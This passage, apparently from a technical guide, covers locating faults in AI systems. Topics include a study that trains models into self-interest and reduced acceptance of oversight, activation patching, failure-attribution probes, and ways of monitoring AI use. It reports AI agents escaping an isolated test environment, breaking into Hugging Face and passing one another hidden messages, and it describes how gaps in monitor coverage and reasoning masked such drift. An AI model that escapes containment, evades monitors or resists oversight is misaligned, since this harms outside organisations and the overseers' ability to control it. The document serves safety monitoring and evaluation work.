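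Kaplan used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. He deliberately caused drift by training copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers. For each copy, he replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. This share, or dose, ranged from 0% to 100%.

Kaplan then tested three dispositions. He used 30 questions to test self-interest, meaning whether a model declines resources or powers its task does not require, and another 30 to test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions was worded six ways. To test the third disposition, he used 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another LLM classified the answers, and he measured drift as the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers.

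He compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because harmless training also changes a model. After training on correct advice alone, Qwen with its reasoning switched off had a refusal rate for harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the original model's.

In the null test, each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. It excluded zero in one case for acceptance of oversight and in none for harmful requests.

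Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The table gives the range in percentage points for representative comparisons.

| Model and setting | Self-interest | Acceptance of oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
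| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Most of the noise came from the models' own variability. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better classifier would. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

#### A shift that the overall score missed

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven dispositions on Qwen with reasoning turned on. After fully harmful training, the overall share of acceptable answers changed by −2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4). But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

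The overall score was too imprecise to detect a change of this kind. If the seven dispositions had equal weight and the other five stayed the same, drops of 18 and 16 points would lower the average by 4.9 points. Judging by the width of the interval, the test could reliably detect only overall drops of about 7.6 points or more. A larger test might have detected the shift, but its overall score would not have shown which dispositions had changed.

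Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had moved most. Selecting measures this way tends to exaggerate an effect, so he wrote new questions for both. Fully harmful training lowered the self-interest score on the new questions by 12 points (interval 8 to 17). The oversight result was not robust when Qwen's reasoning was on.

#### The effect of reasoning

The next table compares drift on the self-interest questions with an internal reading for Qwen. Kaplan obtained the reading with published code that finds a direction in the activations associated with power-seeking and measures how far the model has moved along it. A reading of 100% is the shift produced by the fully harmful training.

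| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

At a dose of 75%, the internal reading had already moved 71% of the way, but Qwen with its reasoning on was still within 3 points of the copy that had received only correct advice. A tester who used this setting would have concluded that the harmful training had almost no effect. Switching the reasoning off revealed a drop of 30 points. Similarly, at the same dose, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning and 42% without it.

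A short period of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment with the same dose, the drop was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but the effect was smaller and less certain. Kaplan also looked for cases where the model formed a bad intention in its reasoning and then concealed it. At a dose of 75%, only 6 of 349 replies combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer.

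He suggests that the training, which contained no examples of reasoning, may have changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the model's original safety training. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

#### What the internal readings could not show

The internal reading responded to harmless training as well as harmful training. Training a copy of Qwen on correct advice shifted its power-seeking reading, even though its answers became no more self-interested. That shift was about twice as large as the further shift that harmful content added. Someone who had only the readings from before and after an update could tell that the model had changed, but would need a comparable model with harmless training to judge whether the change was bad. Two copies trained on the same data from different random starting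 points also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

The method partly explains why the readings agreed so closely with the answers the model gave without reasoning. Kaplan took the readings from the prompt with reasoning switched off, before the model had written anything, so they could not reflect how reasoning later affected the answer.

The study covers two small models, two training subjects (it included a shorter test with financial advice) and three dispositions. Most doses had only one training run. The main tests with reasoning on compared copies that ran on different servers. Readings could differ by up to 3 points between servers, about as much as the smallest drift the study could detect. When a model ran out of space before answering, its reply was discarded and the question was asked again, which may have hidden some of the drift. LLMs rated the questions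 as looking like test questions, but drift was no smaller on the ones that looked most artificial.

The readings came from a single layer of each model, which Kaplan had chosen in advance. They track the size of the change as the dose increases, but they do not show which layers or units the training altered.

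## Tracing a fault to a component and testing the claim

An unusual reading inside a component does not show that the component is at fault, because the component may have received a bad input from another part. To find out, engineers have to change something and see how the rest of the system responds. This is simplest in systems made of separate parts, where engineers can record and replace each part's inputs and outputs. The same kind of test works inside a neural network, but the results are easier to misread.

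### Checking every part of a pipeline

The airline has no list of the passages its search should return for each of 10,000 daily messages, so engineers cannot mark every component's output as right or wrong. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, adding "Good morning" to a baggage question should not change the router's label, the retrieved passages or the quoted fee.

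In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) apply such checks to every component of a system. They run the system on an original input and an altered one, and record which components ran and what each produced. A component scores 1 if it satisfies all its expected relations and 0 otherwise. The product of the scores is 1 only if every component passes. When a test fails, an engineer can follow the record from the input to the earliest component that broke a relation.

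That component may still not be the source, because an earlier one may have made a small error that none of its relations covers. SETA therefore also counts violations over many failed tests:

FCᵢ = (failed tests in which component *i* broke a relation) / (all failed tests).

Dividing FCᵢ by the sum for all components gives component *i*'s share of the blame, *α*ᵢ.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tried this on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. An object detector finds signals, signs and other objects in a camera image and passes some of them to five classifiers, one of which reads speed limits. The researchers added effects such as fog and blur to railway photographs. In an altered image, the detector should find no new objects, and the objects it still finds should keep their labels and nearly the same positions. Each classifier should give the same label as before. The table shows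 the shares for five of the ten published effects.

| Component | Brightness | Fog | Motion blur | Snow | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The detector had the largest share for all ten effects, so it is the obvious part to inspect first. The sizes of the shares are harder to interpret because by definition they should add up to 1 for each effect, but their totals range from 0.10 to 1.05. The other three classifiers never ran and scored zero, so they do not explain the discrepancy.

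SETA can also attribute one component's error to another. It adds to a classifier's count whenever the classifier ran for only one of the two images. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector in one image, the speed-sign classifier never receives the sign, and SETA adds to the classifier's count even though the detector missed the sign.

Nobody knew the true source of the failures in the railway test, so the results do not show how often SETA was right. In a separate check on three image classifiers, SETA's accuracy estimates were all within 2 percentage points of the measured values. But the classifier with the lowest estimate had the second-lowest measured accuracy, 0.16 points above the lowest.

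Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the shares as correlations. At the airline, a model that repeats every wrong passage would violate its relations in the same tests as the search, so it would receive as much blame. The relations also test consistency rather than correctness, so the search would have passed on Tuesday, when it returned last year's fee table however customers worded the question.

Replacing one component's output gives stronger evidence. Suppose the engineers rerun a failed conversation but replace the search result with the current fee table. If the model then quotes $55, the error came from the search result. If it still quotes $40, something after the search is also at fault.

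### Comparing identical machines

When a system has many identical parts, each part can serve as a baseline for the others. Companies train LLMs on thousands of machines that do equal shares of the work and wait for one another at every step. One slow machine therefore slows the whole job, and the overall speed does not show which machine is slow.

*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues) describes a monitor that ByteDance used on such jobs for over a year. The jobs had two faults a day on average. Engineers searching by hand took an average of more than half an hour to find the faulty machine, and sometimes days.

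Comparing machines with one another cancels out changes in workload that affect them all. Suppose every machine uses 90% of its processing capacity, and the job then enters a lighter phase in which they all use 60%. A monitor that compared each machine with its own past would flag every machine, but the differences between machines are still zero. If one machine then drops to 20% while the rest stay at 60%, it differs from the others by 40 percentage points and can be identified.

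Minder examines one measurement at a time, such as processor use or network traffic, starting with those most sensitive to faults. A small neural network first removes noise from the readings. Minder then calculates how far each machine's recent readings are from those of every other machine and adds up the distances. The machine with the largest total becomes a suspect if it exceeds a threshold. Minder raises an alarm only if the same machine remains the suspect for about four minutes.

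Deng and colleagues evaluated Minder on faults from real jobs and compared it with a version of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Minder | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Minder without the four-minute rule | 75.7% | 77.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.8% | 76.7% |

The paper counts an alarm against precision only if there was no fault at all, whereas precision is normally the share of all alarms that are correct. An alarm for the wrong machine during a real fault lowers recall instead. The missing 11.7% of recall therefore includes both missed faults and alarms for the wrong machine, which the paper does not separate. The tests covered only single-machine faults that engineers could later confirm.

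Each check takes 3.6 seconds on average, but Minder takes longer to find a fault because checks might run every eight minutes and the abnormal readings must last for four. Minder is still much faster than a search by hand.

An alarm shows which machine has a fault but not what the fault is. Processor use was abnormal in 80% of memory errors, 75% of cases where a graphics card dropped out and every case where a network card did. Because these faults produce many of the same signals, engineers still need to examine the machine.

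The comparison fails when many machines go wrong together. Restarting one network switch took 32 of about 600 machines offline, and Minder could hardly distinguish them from the rest. The effects spread within milliseconds, while the monitor received readings only once a second.

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) has machines with the same role repeat part of the calculation from identical inputs, then compares short fingerprints of the results. This can expose a processor that returns wrong numbers without any error message. The method explicitly requires more than half of the group to be healthy. Comparing two machines can reveal a disagreement but not which machine is wrong. If most machines share a fault, the healthy ones look like the outliers, and if all of them share it, their results match and the comparison misses the fault.

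The airline could send the same question to each of its ten search servers. If one server had an outdated copy of the policies, it would return a different answer from the other nine. Tuesday's upload affected all ten, so they would all have returned $40.

Some errors appear only when the machines work together on the original job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a group test for these cases, in which engineers replay the job twice, grouping the machines differently each time. If 24 machines are arranged in a grid, the first replay could find the faulty row and the second the faulty column, and the machine where they cross is the suspect. This works if only one machine is faulty, which was usually the case at ByteDance. The company uses the test as a last resort. In 19 large jobs, removing machines after real-time checks resolved 32.5% of failures, retrying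 the job resolved 22.7% and undoing recent code changes resolved 9.2%.

### Activation patching

An engineer with access to a network's activations can replace them in much the same way as the airline replaced the output of its search. Suppose the search now works and returns the page with the $55 fee. The model quotes $55 when a customer simply asks for the price of a second bag. But when the customer mentions that a friend paid $40, the model quotes $40. Activation patching looks for the part of the network responsible:

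1. Run the good case, the plain question, and save the activations.
2. Run the bad case, the question with the remark, and measure how strongly the model prefers the wrong answer.
3. Run the bad case again, but replace one activation with the saved one and let the network continue from there.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards the good case, then repeat the test at other sites.

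A convenient measure is the margin *m* between the logits of the two answers. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities, and a margin of 2 makes one answer e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a network that makes predictions from tables, reports results of this kind as a restoration score:

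restoration = (*m*_patched − *m*_bad) / (*m*_good − *m*_bad).

If the margin in favour of $55 is 3 in the good case, −2 in the bad case and 2 after the replacement, the score is

(2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8.

The patch has restored 80% of the difference, and the model quotes $55 again. A patch can replace the activations of a whole layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) or a single neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that a patch can also replace activations within a subspace, which is a set of directions that run across many neurons.

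### What an intervention has to show

A high restoration score alone is weak evidence that a component is at fault. Copying the last layer's entire output at the final token always gives a score of 1, whatever went wrong earlier, because the model calculates its next token from that output alone.

The intervention also has to be selective. Suppose the engineers test three sites in conversations where the friend's remark changed the answer, and in matched conversations where the remark weakened the model's preference for $55 but didn't change the answer.

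| Activation copied from the good case | Restoration, answer changed | Restoration, answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, final token | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer 20, final token | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Layer 12, at the fee in the policy page | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The site in layer 12 has the lowest score but is the best candidate for explaining why the answer changed. Layer 20 probably carries general information about the answer. The engineers should also check that the patch doesn't change other replies, such as the one about the fee for a first bag.

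Any disturbance can change what a network does, so the site must also outperform random alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a thorough control that repeats the entire procedure with random activations, including ranking the attention heads and combining the best ones. The control includes these steps because selecting the best of many results makes even random effects look impressive.

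Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how much it matters to compare an intervention with random controls. They trained a probe on the activations of DeepSeek-14B to detect whether its reasoning identified a security vulnerability in a piece of code. They then replaced the part of each activation along the probe's direction with its average value, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so much of the effect may have come from disturbing the activations at all. The evidence that the probe's direction had a larger effect than random ones was borderline, and the researchers could read the verdicts both before and after the change in only 36 of the cases.

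According to *reward-lens* (2026), copying an activation from a good run into a bad one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a bad activation into a good run tests whether the good one is necessary. Setting a component's output to zero also tests what happens without it, but the rest of the network may never normally receive that value.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Patching should restore the behaviour, removing the suspected part should destroy it, and a simpler replacement for that part should preserve it. The result should also hold for examples the researchers did not use to find the part.

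### A behaviour that patching could not locate

Li and colleagues applied these standards to a behaviour similar to the model's response to the friend's remark. They gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. With the claim, the model chose that answer on 112 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the claim.

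The change was easy to detect from outside the network. GPT-5.4, given the question, reasoning, final answer and answer key, correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, because that answer was the professor's in the changed cases and the correct one in the others. GPT-5.4's success therefore did not show that the reasoning helped it, let alone where in the network the change occurred.

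Li and colleagues then ran seven patching tests, copying activations from runs without the claim into runs with it. They compared restoration in cases where the answer had changed with restoration in control cases where it had not. The tests covered different layers and positions, including the point where the model gives its answer after reasoning.

The only test with a positive result scanned six layers and the last 24 input tokens in 33 changed cases and 33 matched controls to find sites where patching helped the changed cases more than the controls. This difference in benefit was negative when the researchers patched the selected sites together, and also when they chose sites using some of the changed cases and tested them on the rest.

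Chance could easily produce the initial result, because the scan covered 6 × 24 = 144 sites. If none of them mattered and the results were independent, the best site would still show an advantage of about 2.6 standard errors on average.

The negative results do not prove that there was no site. The restoration score divides by the gap between the good and bad cases, and this gap can differ greatly between groups. A patch that adds 0.2 to the margin restores all of the loss if the professor's claim lowers the margin from 3 to 2.8 in a control case, but only 4% if the claim lowers it from 3 to −2 in a changed case. The researchers also limited scores to the range from 0 to 1, which hides differences between patches that reach the maximum. They conclude that either the behaviour is spread across the network or their methods were too limited to locate it.

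### Hidden states of a model that reads the log

Like SOAP, two other methods have an open model read the log of a failed run, then look for the decisive step in that model's activations (often called hidden states). Because these activations don't come from the agents that failed, they can help identify a step in the log but not a component inside the failing model.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, first measured how well such representations separate decisive steps from others without further training. They used the silhouette index. For each step, let *a* be its average distance from other steps of the same kind and *b* its average distance from steps of the other kind. The index is the average of

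(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and ranges from −1 to 1. On Who&When, the benchmark of failed agent runs, the best untrained representation scored 0.17 for the hand-crafted system and 0.03 for the algorithm-generated ones. An index of 0.03 means, for example, that a decisive step is on average 0.30 away from other decisive steps and 0.31 away from ordinary ones.

ReCast uses 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to train a network that converts hidden states into more useful representations. This raised the index to 0.59 and 0.29. The method found the right step in 33.3% of the hand-crafted runs and 45.4% of the algorithm-generated ones. Methods such as FALAT and SOAP have results in the same range, although the models and test runs differ.

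Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro, whose errors were planted, after training on part of the same benchmark. Some of the difference comes from the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna, judging one step at a time without special training, found 63.6% of the faulty steps in Who&When Pro but only 32.0% in the algorithm-generated runs from Who&When. Training on similar runs probably explains some of the rest, so the 91.4% figure is a poor guide to performance on a new system.

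Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of seven small models. The probes found the correct step more often than the same models did when asked directly. For Qwen 7B, the probe found the correct step in 47.6% of algorithm-generated runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. On hand-crafted runs, the probe found it in 28.6% (8 of 28) and the best prompt in 7.1% (2 of 28).

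Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that does not appear in their outputs. But the comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled runs, unlike the prompted models. Larger models also did better without probes. GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the failing steps in the algorithm-generated runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.3% in the hand-crafted ones.

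The study also tests its explanation with an intervention called grafting. The researchers identified attention heads that often focused on the failing step and others that strongly influenced the model's answer. They pushed the second group towards the step that most heads in the first group focused on. Grafting beat the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of run, and raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs to 30.2%. This supports the claim that the information is usable. Showing that these particular heads matter would require evidence that grafting with random heads produces a smaller improvement.

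### When other parts compensate

Removing a component may have little effect even if the network normally relies on it, because other components can compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose attention head A adds 3 points to the margin for the right fee, and head B normally adds nothing but adds 2 points when A is missing. Removing A then lowers the margin by only 1 point.

| Removed | Margin |
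|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Head A | 2 |
| Head B | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

An engineer who removed one head at a time would conclude that A contributes 1 point and B nothing. To measure A's direct contribution, the engineer can remove A while holding B's output at its normal value. The margin then falls by 3 points, to 0.

This method works only if she knows which part to hold fixed. She could instead remove heads in pairs, but a network with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and a head may have more than one backup. Redundancy can also make patching results hard to interpret, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. If either of two circuits can produce the right answer, repairing one may fully restore the behaviour even though repairing the other would have worked just as well.

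Compensation can also lead engineers to isolate the wrong component long after a fault begins. Suppose an update damages head A, but head B takes over its role and complaints barely rise. If a later update changes B, quality will drop sharply, and engineers who look only at the latest change will blame B. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where removing a workaround exposed an older compiler fault.

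### Finding a problem and changing it

Information can pass through many places in a system. Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the place where a test finds information may not be the best place to change it. The later studies of truthfulness and forgetting gave further reasons to test the location of a fault and its repair separately.

In the airline example, the $40 fee appears in the passage the search returned, the model's activations, its reply and the call to the payment tool. Correcting it at any of these places would prevent the overcharge, but the problem began with the format of the uploaded policy. Instructing the model that a second bag costs $55 would also stop the complaints, but it would cause a new error the next time the fee changed.

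Activation patching finds where a signal takes effect in a neural network, but that site may only route or combine information from elsewhere. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore uses pairs of models to search the weights for the source. Even with a patching score for a site, an engineer who wants to repair a model needs to compare possible repairs directly, including their side effects.

### Behaviour without a single location

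A fault may have no single faulty component, because a behaviour can depend on many contributions that are each too small to notice. Suppose a network has 1,000 attention heads, and copying the good activations into any one of 40 of them restores 0.025 of the behaviour. If the effects add up, patching all 40 restores it completely. But if restoration varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5, a test with 33 cases has a standard error of 0.09 and would not detect any of the heads individually. The test would need 3,600 cases for one head's effect to equal three standard errors.

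Such a behaviour is distributed, but the group of 40 heads is still a useful location for it. A random group of 40 would contain only one or two of those heads on average and restore about 0.04. If all 1,000 heads instead contributed 0.001 each, every group of 40 would restore 0.04, and naming any one group would be arbitrary.

A behaviour can also be spread across many neurons but concentrated in one direction in activation space. Patching single neurons might not reveal it, even though patching that direction restores the behaviour. A failure to find a compact site therefore applies only to the kinds of component the researchers tested.

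If no small set of components produces the behaviour, engineers can still work at a coarser level. The airline could add examples of mistaken remarks to the model's training data, change the model's instructions, or check every quoted fee against the policy page before the customer sees it. Engineers can test each of these measures on new conversations, and none requires knowing which heads produced the wrong fee.

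## Choosing a set of monitors and testing whether it locates faults

After restoring the baggage policy, the airline's engineers have to decide which monitors would find the next fault sooner. Local monitors alone may not be enough, even though the engineers traced the last fault from one overall figure to a single document. A monitor that scores one item at a time can miss problems that exist only across many conversations or in the relation between two parts.

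### Problems that no single conversation shows

A user may ask an AI model that can operate a computer to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to explain why Anthropic needed more than classifiers that score single interactions. Each click can look harmless on its own, so averaging the scores of a thousand clicks would not reveal the fraud.

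Their method first uses an LLM to condense each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens about what the user wanted and what happened. The LLM then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions so that a reviewer can check the evidence. Anthropic's reviewers rated 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole users highly reliable but give no comparable figure for them.

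Anthropic also looks for patterns across users with Clio, a system that summarises conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were acting together, and Anthropic removed them.

Clio can also locate weaknesses in local monitors. Anthropic compared how often its safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning another model rated them. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they differed were the most useful for finding these weaknesses. The classifiers had often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and missed translations of sexually explicit text.

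Clio reports only patterns that many conversations share, so it would miss a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

### Faults between steps

When the airline's code cuts a paragraph off a policy page, the fault lies in the relation between the search and the model. Hafez and colleagues propose two ways to measure such relations in a conversation. Closure holds if what one turn returns is what the next turn receives, allowing for any intended change such as shortening. Contribution measures how much a message reduces the uncertainty about what comes next:

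contribution = 1 − *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *A*) / *H*(*S*′ | *S*).

Here *S* is the message one side received, *A* is its reply, *S*′ is the next message it receives, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If *S* leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the next message and knowing the reply reduces this to 1.5 bits, the contribution is 0.25.

When Hafez and colleagues replaced replies with others from the same conversation, the contribution typically fell by 87% to 92%. The measure therefore responds to whether messages belong together, but nobody has shown that it detects faults. The conversations contained no known faults, and closure held automatically because the logs stored each message only once. Testing closure requires separate records of what left one step and what reached the next. With those records, the airline could find the missing paragraph just by comparing the two texts.

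### When local explanations miss a global shift

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, studied a different blind spot. They applied TreeSHAP, which divides a single prediction among the inputs that led to it, to models that make predictions from tables. In one test, they trained a model on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, then altered the age and race columns in the test data. In this test, a false positive is a person the model wrongly predicts will reoffend.

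| Group | False positives before | False positives after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Privileged | 10.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group, and the TreeSHAP explanations remained largely stable. Age was not among the five most important inputs before or after the change. The explanations may have been correct, because the model was still applying the same rules. The data had changed, but an explanation of a single prediction does not describe the data.

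A classifier trained to distinguish old data from new can detect such a shift, but it does not identify the input responsible. FMMO therefore combines several checks and raises an alert if any of them detects a change. It raised an alert in all 22 reported combinations of data, noise and model, including one where the AUROC moved only from 87.00% to 86.99%. Zafar and colleagues did not test it on unchanged data, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Its checks also could not have measured the rise in false positives, because that requires knowing the correct answers.

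### Cost, access and privacy

Local monitors work better when a fault is rare or when its evidence lies within a single run. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective for detecting cheating on coding tasks than reading only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, in this way.

| | Aggregate monitors | Local monitors |
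|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low for a complaint rate, higher for summaries | Grows with the number of items scored |
| Access | Feedback and counts, or the text of conversations | Text, logs, reasoning or activations |
| Privacy | Can hide individuals, though summaries may leak details | Staff often need to read individual cases |
| Coverage | Broad patterns in the traffic counted | Single cases, but only where a monitor runs |

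The difference in cost is smaller than it seems, because an LLM has to read every conversation before it can summarise them. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about $5 a day for an airline with 10,000 conversations a day. Local monitoring can also be made cheaper with a cascade that sends only uncertain cases to an LLM.

Privacy often conflicts with localisation. Clio normally discards small groups and private details, so investigators lose much of what they need. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Sumers and colleagues restrict access to summaries in the same way as access to the original text. Even summaries designed for wider release may expose private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) recovered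 such details from invented medical conversations processed with a local copy of Clio.

### Traffic that the monitors did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI already had monitors reading its models' chains of thought in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations involved in this incident.

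A silent monitor is evidence only about the traffic it covered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agents in an evaluation are misbehaving, and a monitor would detect this 90% of the time. If the monitor covers the evaluation and raises no alarm, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%,

assuming it never raises false alarms. If the monitor does not cover the evaluation, the chance is still 10%.

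OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, its investigators had used hindsight to make their monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour.

Besides coverage, the response to detected problems was an issue. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected suspicious scanning on the research network on 27 June. Staff traced it to an evaluation but advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and the activity continued.

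Part of the problem was also that agents in different runs, which should have worked separately, left one another messages on a shared software server. OpenAI later found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant during one of the model's training runs, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A monitor that counted every case equally would not have shown this increase.

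Gaps in coverage can also be hard to see from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a review of Anthropic's internal monitoring by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agent traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. Operators therefore need to check which monitors actually ran on each kind of traffic, as well as which they intended to run. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

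### Asking where as well as whether

Even with full coverage, a high detection rate can be misleading. For example, experiments on introspection test whether a language model can report changes to its own activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Ely Hahami and colleagues in which altering a model's activations could bias it towards answering "yes". A "yes" to "Was anything altered?" therefore did not show that the model had noticed the alteration.

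Asking for the location makes this bias less of a problem. A model that always answers "yes" is right in every altered case, but one that guesses among ten possible places is right only 10% of the time. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the activations at one of ten labelled words, or at none, and asked the model to name the place or answer "none". The table shows three of their results.

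| Model and labels | Right place, when altered | "None", when unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, digits in order | 84.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen, digits in order | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama, shuffled digits | 35.7% | 13.3% |

With shuffled digits, Llama found the right place more than three times as often as chance, but it also named a place in 87% of unaltered cases. A test without unaltered cases would have missed these false alarms. Models can also be biased towards certain labels, so the test has to vary which place is altered.

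Zou and colleagues found that one group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported a change, and another influenced which place it named. Resetting the first group to its normal outputs suppressed reports even when the second group still carried information about the place, so detection and localisation can fail separately within a single model.

A model can also answer wrongly when the information is present inside it. Rubin and colleagues altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences. In a published version from early in its training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. When the researchers made the alteration at a later layer, the finished model identified the sentence only 37.7%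 of the time.

### Planting known faults

The airline can test its own monitors in a similar way. Its engineers plant faults in a copy of the assistant and replay stored conversations on it, so that no customer encounters the faults. Replayed conversations produce no customer complaints, so the engineers replace the complaint rate with the rate at which an LLM judge flags replies as wrong.

1. The engineers prepare five different faults for each of five places: the router, the search, the code that assembles the prompt, the model and the tool.
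2. They choose four traffic mixes: an ordinary weekday, a weekend, a holiday rush and a day with many messages in Portuguese.
3. They plant each fault alone under every mix, which takes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 runs.
4. They plant faults in pairs. Five places form ten pairs, and five combinations for each pair under four mixes take 200 runs.
5. They replay each mix 25 times without a fault, for another 100 runs. Like null tests, these measure false alarms.
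6. For every run, they record whether there was an alarm, which place the monitors named, and which monitors actually ran. A missing reading does not count as "no alarm".

Someone other than the person who sets the thresholds should choose the faults, and the monitors must not have access to the answers.

Suppose the first set consists of the flag rate and an LLM that reads the flagged messages and the replies to them, then either names one place as the location of the fault or declines to answer. The table gives invented results for the 100 runs with a single fault each.

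| Place of the fault | Runs | Detected | Right place | Wrong place | No place named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 20 | 17 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Search | 20 | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Prompt assembly | 20 | 18 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Model | 20 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Tool | 20 | 19 | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

The monitors detect 90% of the faults but locate only 30%. In 40 of the 90 correct alarms (44%), they name the wrong place. This false isolation is worse than naming no place because it sends engineers to the wrong part. If 38 of those 40 wrong answers were "the model", the monitors named the model 52 times and were right 14 times. In use, that answer would be wrong about three times in four, provided real faults are spread across the five places as evenly as the planted ones.

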